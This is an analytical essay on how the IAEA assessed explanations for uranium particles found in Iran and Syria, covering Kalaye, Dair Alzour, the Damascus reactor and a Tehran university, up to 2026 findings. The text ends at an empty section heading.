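The Arms Control Association's *Agency Report Offers Mixed View on Iran* quotes a diplomat in Vienna and a US State Department official who thought that, for practical purposes, only the LEU question remained. The US official added that if Iran had made the LEU, this would probably reveal only hidden experiments with P-1 centrifuges. That would be much less alarming than secret HEU production, but it would still mean Iran had lied about the 1.2% limit.

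The IAEA hoped that a better history of the centrifuge programme would help settle the matter. In January 2005 Iran provided shipping documents for four deliveries in 1994 and 1995, but the documents did not detail what was delivered, and Iran said that few such records had been kept. They also suggested that deliveries had begun in January 1994, although Iran had dated its first meeting with the suppliers to October of that year. Iran then said that one of its representatives had made two earlier trips, in August and December 1993, and stamps in his passport appeared to confirm this.

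Without packing lists, the IAEA could not easily link a type of particle to a particular consignment, so it was hard to test whether different consignments had caused the different contamination at Natanz and Kalaye. At the end of January 2006, the agency was still investigating where the low-enriched uranium and some of the highly enriched uranium had come from.

### Where did the 36% uranium come from?

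In 2004, Kerr's *IAEA Iran Probe Winding Down; Dispute With U.S., EU Countries* quoted a diplomatic source close to the IAEA who said that the 36% particles had apparently come from Soviet-made equipment that reached Iran through China and Pakistan. The source said that the 54% particles came from Pakistani centrifuges, and that imported components could probably account for all the particles, though confirming this would take some time.

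A separate piece of contaminated equipment could explain why the 36% uranium was concentrated in so few places. But this explanation came from an anonymous diplomat, who did not identify the equipment, and the IAEA did not confirm it in its reports of November 2004 or September 2005.

By November 2007, the issue was no longer on the agency's list of open questions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007) discussed only the contamination at a technical university in Tehran and did not mention the 36% particles or the LEU. The Soviet origin of the 36% uranium is therefore best treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

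The same report largely closed the questions about the P-1 centrifuges. Under a work plan agreed with the IAEA in August 2007, Iran answered written questions and let the agency interview officials. The agency also had information from members of the supply network. It concluded that Iran's account of acquiring P-1 technology in 1987 was consistent with the other evidence. It also found that Libya had originally ordered most of the items that the network delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996 under a 1993 offer.

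These findings made the contamination explanation more credible because people outside Iran had confirmed important parts of the purchasing history, but the findings did not show that the history was complete. The IAEA's conclusion covered the centrifuge work that Iran had declared, and the agency continued to check for any undeclared work.

### What the verdict did not excuse

Iran's explanation for the HEU depended on secret purchases from a smuggling network. Iran said its officials had met the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. The IAEA did not include these purchases in its list of Iran's safeguards failures, which concerned nuclear material, facilities and cooperation with inspectors. But the purchases showed that the programme was larger and older than Iran had first claimed.

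Besides the unreported UF6 and the centrifuge tests at Kalaye, the list included experiments in laser enrichment and plutonium separation. Iran had also often failed to cooperate, "as evidenced by extensive concealment activities". None of these findings depended on where the HEU particles had come from, so the September 2005 verdict did not change any of them.

The supply network had also given Iran a 15-page document that was more worrying than the contaminated parts. In January 2006 the IAEA described it as a document on turning UF6 into uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, which the agency related to the manufacture of nuclear weapon components. Iran said it had not asked for the document. On 4 February 2006 the Board asked the Director General to send all the IAEA's reports and resolutions on Iran to the Security Council.

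### American suspicion and Iranian vindication

US officials had seen the HEU as an obvious sign of weapons work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). In June 2004 John Bolton, then the administration's leading official on nuclear issues, suggested to Congress that Iran was lying about the contamination. He pointed out that Iran had first denied enriching any uranium, then denied enriching it beyond 1.2%, and then blamed imported parts when inspectors found uranium enriched to 36%.

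Bolton was right that Iran had repeatedly given false information, but the contamination explanation could still be true, and the evidence came to support it for most of the HEU. His example, the 36% uranium, was better than it may seem, because the IAEA had more trouble identifying its foreign source than that of any other part of the HEU.

After the Pakistani parts had been analysed, a senior official told Linzer that "the biggest smoking gun that everyone was waving" was gone. Lewis, in *IAEA Clears Iran on HEU*, thought this exaggerated how much the US government had relied on the particles. He could find only one senior Bush administration official who had publicly expressed disbelief in Iran's explanation, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage, who answered "No" when asked in October 2003 whether he believed it. Lewis also noted that US speeches to the IAEA in November 2004 and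 May 2005 listed several reasons to suspect a weapons programme but did not mention the contamination.

Iran claimed vindication. *Iranian Nuclear Policy & Activities* (2005), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, declared the question of the HEU's source resolved, though the IAEA verdict it quoted included the qualifiers "on balance" and "most". Iran also complained that the Board had passed resolutions against it before the technical work was finished. The complaint has some merit, because the case against Iran on the HEU weakened as the IAEA obtained more samples. But Iran had delayed that work by refusing access to Kalaye and hiding the centrifuges that had been there.

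Iran also denied concealment, arguing that its safeguards agreement required it to report a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. This is a reasonable defence for not reporting Natanz earlier, as the IAEA visited the plant before Iran had put any uranium into it, but it does not work for Kalaye, where Iran had used UF6 without reporting the material or the facility.

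## Did the uranium at Dair Alzour come from Israeli munitions?

The uranium almost certainly did not come from Israeli munitions, although nobody has tested the missiles that Syria blamed. In February 2009 the IAEA gave Syria's explanation a low probability because the particles did not resemble what uranium munitions would leave. Israel would not describe its weapons and Syria would not give access to their remains, so the agency had nothing like the Pakistani centrifuge parts that had helped it check Iran's explanation. In 2011 it concluded, mostly from other evidence, that the bombed building had very likely been a reactor. It confirmed this in 2026, after Syria's new government disclosed a hidden store of reactor fuel.

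### A cleared site

Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. The United States did not give the IAEA its information about the site until April 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Raises Suspicions on Syrian Site* (2008). According to the US information, the reactor was not yet operational and no nuclear material had been brought into it.

By then, little was left to inspect. Satellite images showed the IAEA that Syria had removed a significant fraction of the equipment and material within seven weeks of the raid, then demolished and buried the rest. Chaim Braun of Stanford University wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2011 that workers had also poured sand from a nearby hill into the reactor cavity and put up a large metal structure on top.

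IAEA inspectors visited the site on 23 June 2008. In November, the agency reported that Syria had let them into every building still standing and allowed them to take environmental samples. But Syria gave them no documents about the destroyed building and did not let them visit three other locations that some member states had linked to the site. Satellite images indicated that landscaping and the removal of large containers had begun at those locations shortly after the agency first asked to go there.

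*IAEA Report on Syria* (Albright and Brannan, 2009) says the samples included soil from around the destroyed building. Laboratories found graphite, stainless steel and what the IAEA called a significant number of natural uranium particles. The uranium was produced by human processing, and Syria had declared none of that type.

The clearing limits what anyone can infer from these samples. Earth-moving buries, dilutes and spreads dust, so the soil that inspectors collected in 2008 may have held little of what was in the building before the raid, and may have held dust from elsewhere.

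### Syria's explanation

The IAEA sent Syria the results on 22 October 2008, and Syria replied on 11 November. Syria therefore chose its explanation after it knew the laboratories' findings.

Syria called it strange that some samples contained "a very limited number" of processed uranium particles, given that Israeli missiles of unknown composition had destroyed the site. It pointed out that one sample had three uranium particles, while four others taken within 30 metres had none. Syria said the only explanation was that the missiles had contained uranium to make them more destructive, and asked the IAEA to check what they were made of. It also argued that the samples showed no materials from the construction of a reactor, and that even the Americans said the building had never operated.

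The small number of particles would be a good argument against a working fuel plant, which should leave uranium dust everywhere. It is a weaker argument against an unfinished reactor without fuel, where a few grains might have come in on clothing or equipment. The small number is also hard to reconcile with Syria's own explanation. A missile with enough uranium to add to its destructive power would presumably contain at least a kilogram, which could make a quadrillion particles of one picogram each. Most of the metal might have stayed in large fragments that Syria later removed, but one would still expect a lot of dust.

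The uneven distribution is more interesting. If three particles land independently in five equal samples, the chance that they all end up in the same one is

(1/5)² = 0.04,

or 4%. The particles were therefore probably clustered, though Syria had picked out these five samples because they looked odd, which makes the figure less impressive. Clustering does little for the missile explanation, since an explosion would tend to spread fine dust over a wide area. A single contaminated object could have left several grains in one spot, and so could a bulldozer that had pushed a patch of dirty soil there.

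### What would a uranium missile leave behind?

Arms makers use uranium because it is very dense and burns when it strikes a hard target. They normally use depleted uranium, a plentiful by-product of enrichment, and often add a little titanium to strengthen it. On impact, some of the metal melts and burns, producing fine oxide dust that includes rounded, once-molten droplets. Analysts testing Syria's explanation would therefore look for depleted uranium, traces of titanium and particles formed at high temperature.

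The uranium particles found at Dair Alzour were natural uranium. In November 2008 a senior UN official, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said that "not one single depleted uranium particle has been found so far". The official also said that the particles could have been reactor fuel but needed further analysis, and that their extremely small size made their exact composition harder to determine.

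A missile could in principle contain natural uranium, which is as dense as depleted uranium. But its maker would have little reason to use it, because depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, would do the same job, while natural uranium can be enriched or used as reactor fuel. The particles would therefore be much less likely to be natural uranium if they came from a missile than if they came from work on a reactor that runs on natural uranium, as the alleged one would have.

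A third possible source was yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that Syria had extracted in small amounts from phosphates in projects supported by the IAEA. Inspectors had seen hundreds of kilograms of it at a plant in Homs in 2004. In its November 2008 letter, Syria did not suggest that any of this yellowcake had reached Dair Alzour. If it had, it would have needed to explain why yellowcake was at a military site that it said had nothing to do with nuclear work.

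### A low probability

In February 2009 the IAEA assessed that there was "a low probability" that missiles had introduced the uranium, because the isotopes, chemical composition and shape of the particles were all inconsistent with what it would expect from uranium-based munitions. By then, further laboratory work had found more particles of processed uranium in the samples.

The isotopes are strong evidence against ordinary munitions, but Syria could reply that the missiles were unusual and contained natural uranium. The particles' shape is harder to explain, because natural uranium would melt and burn on impact just as depleted uranium does. The strength of the chemical evidence depends on what the laboratories found, and on whether they looked for an added metal and could have detected it in such small grains. The IAEA's report did not include this information, describe the particles'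 shapes or give any isotope measurements, so outsiders could not check how far the particles differed from munition residue.

Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, rejected the finding that same month, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). He also denied that inspectors had found graphite. Braun later wrote that the IAEA had "refuted" the missile claim, but the agency had only called it improbable. It was still trying to establish where the uranium came from, including whether it was connected with particles from a research reactor in Damascus.

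### Could aircraft have scattered the uranium?

In September 2010 the IAEA also assigned a low probability to "aerial dispersion" of the uranium from the planes involved in the raid, an idea it later attributed to Syria. It based this assessment partly on how the particles were distributed among the sampling locations.

This idea needed a different test, because an aircraft could scatter uranium of any composition. Someone who wanted to make the site look nuclear would choose natural uranium and would not need to melt it. But dust released from the air should settle fairly evenly over neighbouring patches of ground. Syria itself observed that one sample contained three particles and four nearby samples contained none. This counts against aerial dispersion, although the earth-moving could have disturbed an even layer.

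In May 2011, the IAEA changed its stated grounds for judging it improbable that the particles came from missiles or aerial dispersion. It based this judgment on "their morphology and distribution", meaning the particles' shape and where they were found. It no longer mentioned isotopes or chemical composition, which it had still cited in November 2009, and it did not explain the omission.

One possible reason is that the new sentence covered both explanations at once, and composition reveals little about uranium that someone might have scattered on purpose. Another is that the agency had become less sure of what it could infer from the composition of such tiny grains. The change makes it harder to know which evidence the agency relied on most. However, the agency never changed its verdict on the missiles, and it cited shape as one of its reasons both times.

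### Why nobody tested the missiles

The most direct test would have been to examine the weapons. The IAEA asked Israel what the missiles contained and tried to sample their remains in Syria.

On 26 November 2008 the IAEA asked Israel for information that would show whether its munitions could have been the source. Israel replied on 24 December that it rejected Syria's claims and "could not have been the source of the uranium particles", but gave no details. On 20 May 2009 the agency asked for specific information about the munitions. It had received no answer by November, and in May 2011 it reported that Israel had provided nothing further.

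Israel's denial was probably true, but it was weak evidence, because Israel would have had reason to say the same if its missiles had contained uranium. Its silence about the details is not very informative either. Armed forces rarely disclose what is in their weapons, and listing the munitions in 2009 would have meant admitting to the raid, which Israel did not officially do until 2018.

Syria was in a better position to support its claim, since the missiles had exploded on its territory. In its November 2008 letter to Syria, the IAEA asked to sample the debris and any salvaged equipment, and to see any assessment Syria had made of the materials used in the bombing. Later requests explicitly included the remains of the munitions. A few swipe samples from missile fragments might have settled the matter within months. Syria provided no fragments or assessment, even though it had asked the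 agency to find out what the missiles were made of.

Syria refused access. It said it had disposed of the debris, which made access impossible, and that it had no obligation to provide more information because Dair Alzour and the three related locations were military and non-nuclear. The IAEA replied that safeguards agreements contain no exception for military sites, and it offered to arrange visits in a way that would protect military secrets. Syria did not accept. Whatever else the refusal shows, it left Syria's explanation unverified.

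The IAEA could also have sought a special inspection, a procedure that requires a state to give access beyond routine inspections. By 2008 the agency had invoked it only twice, in Romania, at the new government's invitation, and in North Korea, which refused. Braun gives two reasons why the IAEA's staff decided against one in Syria. Meagre results would have made special inspections look less useful in future, while incriminating results might have caused political trouble inside Syria and in its peace talks with Israel. A special inspection might also have found little left of the missiles by then, if Syria was telling the truth about the debris.

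### "Very likely" a reactor

In May 2011 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to determine the origin of the particles. In the same report it concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. These findings are compatible because the agency had a lot of evidence about the building that did not depend on the uranium.

The alleged reactor was a type that uses graphite to slow neutrons, which lets it run on natural uranium, and gas to carry away heat. North Korea has one at Yongbyon with a heat output of about 25 megawatts. Commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 showed that the Syrian building had similar dimensions, once the IAEA allowed for the large part below ground. Images taken just after the bombing showed features that the agency interpreted as a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers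 and a pond for spent fuel.

Two member states had supplied those post-bombing images, and one of the agency's photographs of the reactor vessel came from a government making the accusation. The IAEA obtained a separate radar image of the ruin to reduce its dependence on these sources. It was consistent with the other images, as far as its resolution allowed.

The cooling system was better evidence, because inspectors had seen much of the equipment themselves. Syria said that the pumps supplied river water to a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres away. But before the raid, the pumping system had no connection to that plant. It had pipes to supply the building, and another pipe ran from the building back to the river, downstream of the pumps. A reactor would be cooled this way, and the pumps had enough capacity for one of 25 megawatts. After the raid, Syria removed sections of the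 return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the treatment plant.

Syria had also argued that the area lacked reliable electricity and large quantities of treated water, and that the country had too few specialists for such a project. The electricity argument was weak. High-voltage equipment was buried at the site, and inspectors saw all the river pumps running. Running them took a significant fraction of the power such a reactor would need.

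Finally, the agency examined Syria's statement that the building was related to missiles. It judged the openings and hatches poorly suited to handling or launching missiles, and a missile building would not have needed so much water. Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at shielding radiation, raised further doubts. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy commission stopped the deliveries after the raid.

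The samples played a smaller part in the assessment. The IAEA said the uranium indicated a connection to nuclear activities at the site. The graphite grains were too small for analysts to tell whether they were pure enough for a reactor, and the types of stainless steel were suitable for both nuclear and other uses. Even without the samples, the layout, the water system and the poor fit with Syria's account would still favour a reactor.

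The timing supports this reading. In November 2010 the IAEA still said it could not rule out a non-nuclear purpose. Six months later it said the building was very likely a reactor, although no inspector had returned to Dair Alzour and the agency had known about the uranium since 2008. Its added confidence must have come mainly from its analysis of the building and the water system, or from a greater willingness to reach a conclusion without Syria's help. The agency noted in its report that absolute proof was unattainable in safeguards work and that it had to draw reasonable inferences.

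On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred it to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against.

### Doubts about the samples

Some people who knew the IAEA well thought it had relied too much on the particles. In 2015 Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, wrote that its first report had not contradicted Syria's claim that there were very few particles. He noted that the report mentioned a significant number of natural uranium particles but did not say that all of them were man-made, so some might have occurred naturally in the soil. He also doubted that there were as many as one would expect if the bombing had destroyed a full load of reactor fuel.

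Jenkins relayed an unnamed former inspector's account of how the uranium traces had originated. In this account, the events began during the June 2008 visit, when a senior inspector asked to use the men's room in a support building that the raid had not destroyed.

In *Other Reasons to Review IAEA's Al-Kibar Conclusions*, Robert Kelley, who had twice directed the IAEA's nuclear inspections in Iraq, joined Jenkins in calling for an expert team to review the inspection data. They wanted an impartial figure, such as former IAEA head Hans Blix, to set up the team. Kelley did not simply take Syria's side, since his study *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* describes the building as presumably a reactor under construction.

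Jenkins's point about natural soil particles is weak. The sentence after the one he cites says that analysis of "these particles" indicated the uranium was anthropogenic, and in February 2009 the agency referred explicitly to a significant number of anthropogenic particles. The absence of a fuel load is not a strong objection either, because the original allegation was that the reactor contained no nuclear material.

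The question of where each sample came from is more serious. If important particles came from inside a surviving building, they would be weaker evidence about the destroyed one, and the distribution argument against aerial dispersion would need rethinking. The account is second-hand and anonymous, and other descriptions mention soil from around the destroyed building. But the IAEA could have resolved much of this doubt by publishing a map of the samples with the number and type of particles in each. An outside review would have been reasonable, although it was unlikely to overturn the finding about the reactor, because that finding depended little on the particles.

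### Uranium at a related location

The IAEA tried again to resolve the case in 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still president. Inspectors took samples at three locations that the agency believed were functionally related to Dair Alzour, and found a significant number of natural uranium particles produced by human activity at one of them. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board in September 2025 that some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate to uranium oxide. This conversion is an early step in making reactor fuel.

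These samples came from elsewhere, although some later accounts, including the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) and Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026), put them at the reactor site. They were therefore not a second test of the soil that Syria said Israeli missiles had contaminated, and they could not show how uranium had reached the bombed building. They did make it more likely that Syria had an undeclared supply of processed natural uranium, which the missiles of 2007 could hardly explain.

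After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities told the IAEA that they had no information that might explain the particles, according to The New Arab's *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria linked to site bombed by Israel* (2025). In June 2025 they let inspectors return to the location to take more samples. They also agreed to cooperate fully on Syria's past nuclear activities.

### The fuel found in 2026

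On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site the agency had not known of, and invited it to inspect any nuclear material there. Grossi went with a team in August. He later said that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026). The inspectors also visited a place where Syria had stored large quantities of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

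Meanwhile, excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered the cooling infrastructure, which the IAEA found consistent with a reactor. In a confidential report of 1 September 2026, the agency confirmed that the building had been a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction. It also established that the fuel had been made in Syria and that the former authorities had failed to report the reactor, fuel plant, fuel store and nuclear material. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that the intentions of the former authorities "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

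The agency also said that one of the three related locations had been used for conversion or fuel fabrication, which would fit the particles reported in 2025. The other two had been used to store construction materials. One of those two held materials in transit to or from Dair Alzour, and Syria had also planned to reprocess spent fuel at that site.

These discoveries leave little reason to blame the missiles for the uranium particles found in 2008. Syria had made tonnes of fuel from processed natural uranium for the building that Israel bombed. Workers or equipment could easily have carried a few grains from the fuel plant to the reactor site, even if no fuel rod ever went there. Syria's old explanation would require Israel to have used an unusual weapon that happened to contain the same grade of uranium as the reactor's fuel. The discoveries also help answer Jenkins's question about the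 missing fuel load, since a large stock of fuel rods had survived in storage.

Still, nobody has publicly traced the particles to the fuel. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the agency had resolved its outstanding questions about Syria, but press accounts of the confidential report do not mention the origin of the 2008 particles. The IAEA could now compare their isotopes and impurities with those of the uranium metal and scrap, if enough of the old samples remains. A match would be much stronger evidence of the source than the shape of the grains is.

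The Board has since removed Syria's non-compliance from its agenda, according to *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file, opens new phase* (Fares, 2026). Britain supported the move but, in its statement to the Board, asked the agency for further updates, including on where the material in Syria had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

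## How were the particles at a Damascus reactor and a Tehran university explained?

Syria eventually said that the uranium at a Damascus research reactor came from small experiments it had not reported. Iran said that the highly enriched uranium (HEU) at a Tehran university came from used Pakistani centrifuge parts, which had come into contact with the university's equipment during a pump repair. The IAEA could examine the sources that the two states named, which it could not do at Dair Alzour, and it found nothing that contradicted either account. But each state named its source only after inspectors had found the uranium, and the first source Syria named turned out to be wrong.

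### Processed uranium in the hot cells

The Miniature Neutron Source Reactor in Damascus is a small research reactor that Syria had declared. Its staff used it for neutron activation analysis, in which they expose a sample of soil or ore to neutrons and identify the elements in it from the radiation it then gives off.

Inspectors took routine samples at the Damascus reactor in August 2008, two months after their visit to Dair Alzour. The results arrived in May 2009, and the IAEA reported that June that they showed particles of anthropogenic natural uranium inside the reactor's hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) and on associated equipment. Syria had not declared such material at the reactor, and the IAEA later noted that Syria had reported no natural uranium anywhere.

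Albright and Brannan asked whether Syria had used some of the uranium intended for Dair Alzour to practise reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel, in the hot cells. Chemists can practise with fresh uranium, which is much less radioactive than spent fuel. This was speculation, but it shows why a few grains in Damascus mattered, since a reactor like the one alleged at Dair Alzour makes plutonium, and Syria would have needed reprocessing to extract it.

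### Reference materials and a container

Syria's first reply, on 1 June 2009, described how staff used the hot cells but did not explain the processed uranium. A week later Syria said the particles had accumulated from samples and reference materials used in activation analysis. Reference materials contain known amounts of an element, and analysts use them to check their measurements. Syria sent a list of these materials and some information about a shielded transport container, which it also considered a possible source.

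According to the IAEA, inspectors tested this explanation on 8 July by sampling the materials that Syria had blamed and taking more swipes around the reactor. The laboratories again found processed natural uranium at several locations and on some equipment, but none in the reference materials or on the container. The IAEA sent Syria these results on 13 October and told the Board in November that they did not support Syria's explanation.

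The negative result is stronger evidence than the clean swipes from the site where Iran's centrifuge parts had been stored about ten years earlier. In Damascus, inspectors sampled the supposed sources themselves, and a source should normally contain more uranium than the surfaces it has contaminated. Even if someone had cleaned the container, any uranium in the reference material would have remained. Syria could have argued that it had used up the material responsible, but it offered a different explanation.

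### An admission of unreported work

At a meeting in Vienna on 2 November 2009, the IAEA gave Syrian officials more details of the results. Syria suggested two other sources for the particles: yellowcake produced in Syria, and a small amount of imported uranyl nitrate that it had never declared. Uranyl nitrate is a salt that chemists make by dissolving uranium in nitric acid, often to purify the uranium.

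Inspectors sampled both materials on 17 November. *IAEA/Syria/BOG Technical Briefing* (2009), a cable from the U.S. Mission in Vienna, reports that IAEA official Max Aparo told member states that Syria had been "very cooperative" over the reactor, but that the Dair Alzour investigation was "stuck". Aparo said that the quantities were in grams, that some of the uranyl nitrate had been made from yellowcake at the reactor, and that Syria should have declared the imported part. He confirmed that the yellowcake came from the pilot plant at Homs.

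The samples matched Syria's description of the materials, but this did not show how uranium had reached the hot cells. It did rule out the imported uranyl nitrate, which was depleted and so could not have left particles of natural uranium. The remaining possible sources were the yellowcake and whatever Syria had made from it.

The IAEA reported that on 31 March 2010 Syria told inspectors more about this work, saying that staff at the reactor had converted tens of grams of nuclear material from yellowcake to uranyl nitrate in 2004. They had wanted to compare natural and depleted uranyl nitrate in irradiation experiments. Syria showed inspectors about 1 kg of yellowcake, small amounts of uranyl nitrate, and samples that it said it had irradiated.

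By then Syria had dropped its contamination defence and was instead admitting undeclared nuclear work at the place where inspectors had found the particles. Such an admission is somewhat credible, since a state has little reason to invent a breach of its own safeguards agreement, but it may admit a small breach to help hide a larger one. Yellowcake from Homs would leave similar particles whether Syria had converted tens of grams or tens of kilograms, and the plant there had held enough for either. In February 2010 the IAEA therefore said it also needed to find out whether Syria had experimented with larger quantities.

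### A year of inconsistencies

Inconsistencies soon appeared in Syria's new account. During the March inspection, the IAEA found another small quantity of undeclared uranyl nitrate, and Syria changed its description of where in the facility the experiments had taken place. In August the agency told Syria that the March samples had raised further inconsistencies, but it did not publish what they were.

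Scientific papers provided a separate check on Syria's account. In November 2009 the IAEA asked Syria about experiments described in open sources. In September 2010 it reported that publications described past experiments with nuclear material that Syria had not declared at the reactor, and pointed to the possible presence of more unreported material. Some of the papers came from Syria's own atomic energy commission and described uranium conversion. The papers are useful evidence because the scientists presumably did not write them with the IAEA's questions in mind.

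The agency also suspected that the commission's waste management department held undeclared nuclear material. Syria denied this in May and August 2010, saying that its declared inventory was complete. According to the IAEA, Syria acknowledged on 28 October that the department held some of the material.

Syria and the agency had agreed on 3 September on a plan of action to resolve these problems, covering the amounts and types of material, the experiments in the publications, the waste and access to Homs. Syria's letters of 28 October did not clear up the questions about the uranyl nitrate and seemed to add new inconsistencies. The next day, Syria's atomic energy commission objected that the Homs plant was not subject to the safeguards agreement. The objection probably had a legal basis, since ordinary yellowcake is not pure enough for full safeguards. But Syria had named Homs as the origin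 of the uranium, and it could hardly expect the agency to accept this without checking.

As late as March 2011 the Carnegie Endowment (2011) summarised the IAEA's view of Syria's explanations as "both incomplete and increasingly inconsistent".

### The samples from Homs

In February 2011, Syria agreed to the Homs visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Allows Uranium Plant Inspection*. Inspectors went there on 1 April and carried out everything they had planned. They took environmental samples and small amounts of yellowcake from specific batches for laboratory analysis. Syria provided some of the documents the agency had requested and made researchers available to discuss the conversion experiments.

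The yellowcake samples let the agency check whether the uranium in Damascus could have come from Homs. The environmental samples could show whether anyone at Homs had processed uranium further than Syria said.

In May 2011 the IAEA reported that the results were "not inconsistent" with Syria's statements about the origin of the uranyl nitrate and the particles, which is weaker than confirming those statements. Inspectors had also verified the undeclared waste on 19 April. The agency decided to address the matter through routine inspections from then on.

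The verdict on the source of the particles seems reasonable, because Syria had named Homs before inspectors sampled the plant, and the results could have contradicted its account. It is harder to judge whether Syria had disclosed all its experiments, because the agency published no measurements from Homs and did not explain how it had resolved each of the 2010 inconsistencies.

The 2026 discoveries make this gap look more serious. When Syria admitted to converting tens of grams, it was presumably already hiding most or all of the 73 tonnes of uranium metal that inspectors later verified. The admission may well have been true, but it revealed almost nothing about the size of Syria's programme.

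The idea of a reprocessing rehearsal also seems more plausible now that the IAEA has linked another Syrian location to planned reprocessing, but press accounts of the agency's findings do not connect the Damascus hot cells with that plan. Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, quote the Institute for Science and International Security as saying that information was still missing about the full scope of the reactor and reprocessing project.

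### The vacuum equipment in Tehran

In January 2006 inspectors sampled equipment at a technical university in Tehran. The samples contained a small number of particles of natural uranium and highly enriched uranium, according to AFP's *Iran* (2006). A UN official told the news agency that the particles were on vacuum equipment, which can be used with centrifuges but has many other uses, and that the uranium was not enriched enough for weapons. Iran told the IAEA that it had not bought or used the equipment for nuclear work, and said it was investigating how the particles might have got there.

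The equipment's history made the find more suspicious. The equipment had apparently come from a physics laboratory at Lavisan-Shian, a military site in Tehran that housed the Physics Research Centre. Lewis (2012) recounts in *Say “Landscape Architect” in Farsi* that the site had drawn attention because of the purchase of two whole-body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person. Iran bulldozed the site before inspectors could visit it, and said the defence ministry had returned the land to the city after a dispute.

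In November 2007, the IAEA largely accepted Iran's history of its early centrifuge work but added that the role of the university "still needs to be examined". Iran had said that neither universities nor the Physics Research Centre supported the early phase of that work, before the supply network's 1993 offer.

Iran eventually said that the vacuum equipment had been used in 1998 to repair a pump at a laboratory that was testing used centrifuge parts from Pakistan. According to Iran, uranium dust spread from the laboratory to the equipment, and from there to the university.

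This is physically plausible because engineers test centrifuge rotors in a vacuum, and a pump that draws air away from a dirty part can also draw in dust. The date also fits Iran's statement that it did not put uranium gas into a centrifuge until 1999. On that account, the foreign parts would have been the obvious source of any enriched uranium in the laboratory in 1998.

The IAEA interviewed people involved, inspected the pump and compared the particles' isotopic signatures with those from Pakistani centrifuge parts. In February 2008 it decided to treat the question as no longer outstanding. *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* describes this as the agency's technical judgment "at this stage" on all but one of the remaining questions about Iran's past activities, and adds that the agency was still seeking corroboration.

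The comparison of particles was the strongest part of this check, because the reference samples did not come from Iran. Pakistan had supplied its parts in 2005, before inspectors had found anything at the university. The interviews were less independent, since the witnesses had worked in Iranian institutions. Inspectors could examine the pump, but its existence could not prove that someone had repaired it with this particular equipment.

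Lewis gives the enrichment of the particles as 36% and 54%. The Pakistani parts would account for the 54% uranium, but inspectors had found 36% uranium mainly at Kalaye Electric and hardly at all on imported parts. If Lewis's figures are right, some of the dust in the laboratory may have come from Kalaye, perhaps on parts that had passed through the contaminated room. That would still be compatible with the pump repair, but Pakistani parts alone would not fully explain the particles. Lewis summarises Iran's explanation as contamination by the supplier and does not mention the pump.

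The IAEA later investigated Lavisan-Shian and the Physics Research Centre again, but it did not reopen the question of the university's equipment. Its November 2011 and December 2015 reports covered possible nuclear weapons work, and later reports covered undeclared uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian. These findings make it somewhat more likely that the equipment had been near undeclared nuclear work before it reached the university, but they do not identify another source for the HEU, because the metal was natural uranium.

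### Can an explanation given after the results be trusted?

How much credit an explanation loses when the state already knows the results depends on how many sources the state could have blamed. Suppose that a state could blame any of ten innocent sources, and that each has a 10% chance of resembling the particles by coincidence. If the state must choose before seeing the results, a false explanation has a 10% chance of matching. If it can wait, the chance that at least one of the ten will match is

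1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or 65%. If the true source would always match, the likelihood ratio in favour of the explanation falls from 10 to about 1.5.

One weakness of Iran's pump explanation is that by 2008 Iran knew the IAEA had traced most of the country's other HEU contamination to foreign centrifuge parts, so blaming Pakistani parts was safe whether or not the story was true. The explanation deserves more credit for naming a repair, a year and a pump, which gave inspectors details to check that Iran could not have learned from the particles.

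Syria had also seen laboratory results before it blamed the yellowcake, and it had just withdrawn another explanation. The match between yellowcake and the particles of processed natural uranium was therefore weak evidence in November 2009. The samples from Homs were stronger evidence, because Syria had named the yellowcake as the source before inspectors took them. A revised explanation can regain trust if it leads to a new test that it could fail. But Syria kept revising details and disclosing more material during 2010, and each change gave the IAEA another reason to doubt that Syria had told it everything.

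## How have Iran's explanations for particles found since 2019 fared?

The IAEA has closed its questions about the uranium particles found at Marivan, an old explosives test site, and at the Fordow enrichment plant. Iran's explanations for both fitted the evidence, though the IAEA did not confirm either one. It has rejected every explanation for the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin, where Iran now says that saboteurs planted the uranium. Iran had declared Fordow but not the other three sites. The agency set out its findings on those three in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) and, more fully, in a report of the same title (2025) that the Board had requested.

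### The scrapyard at Turquzabad

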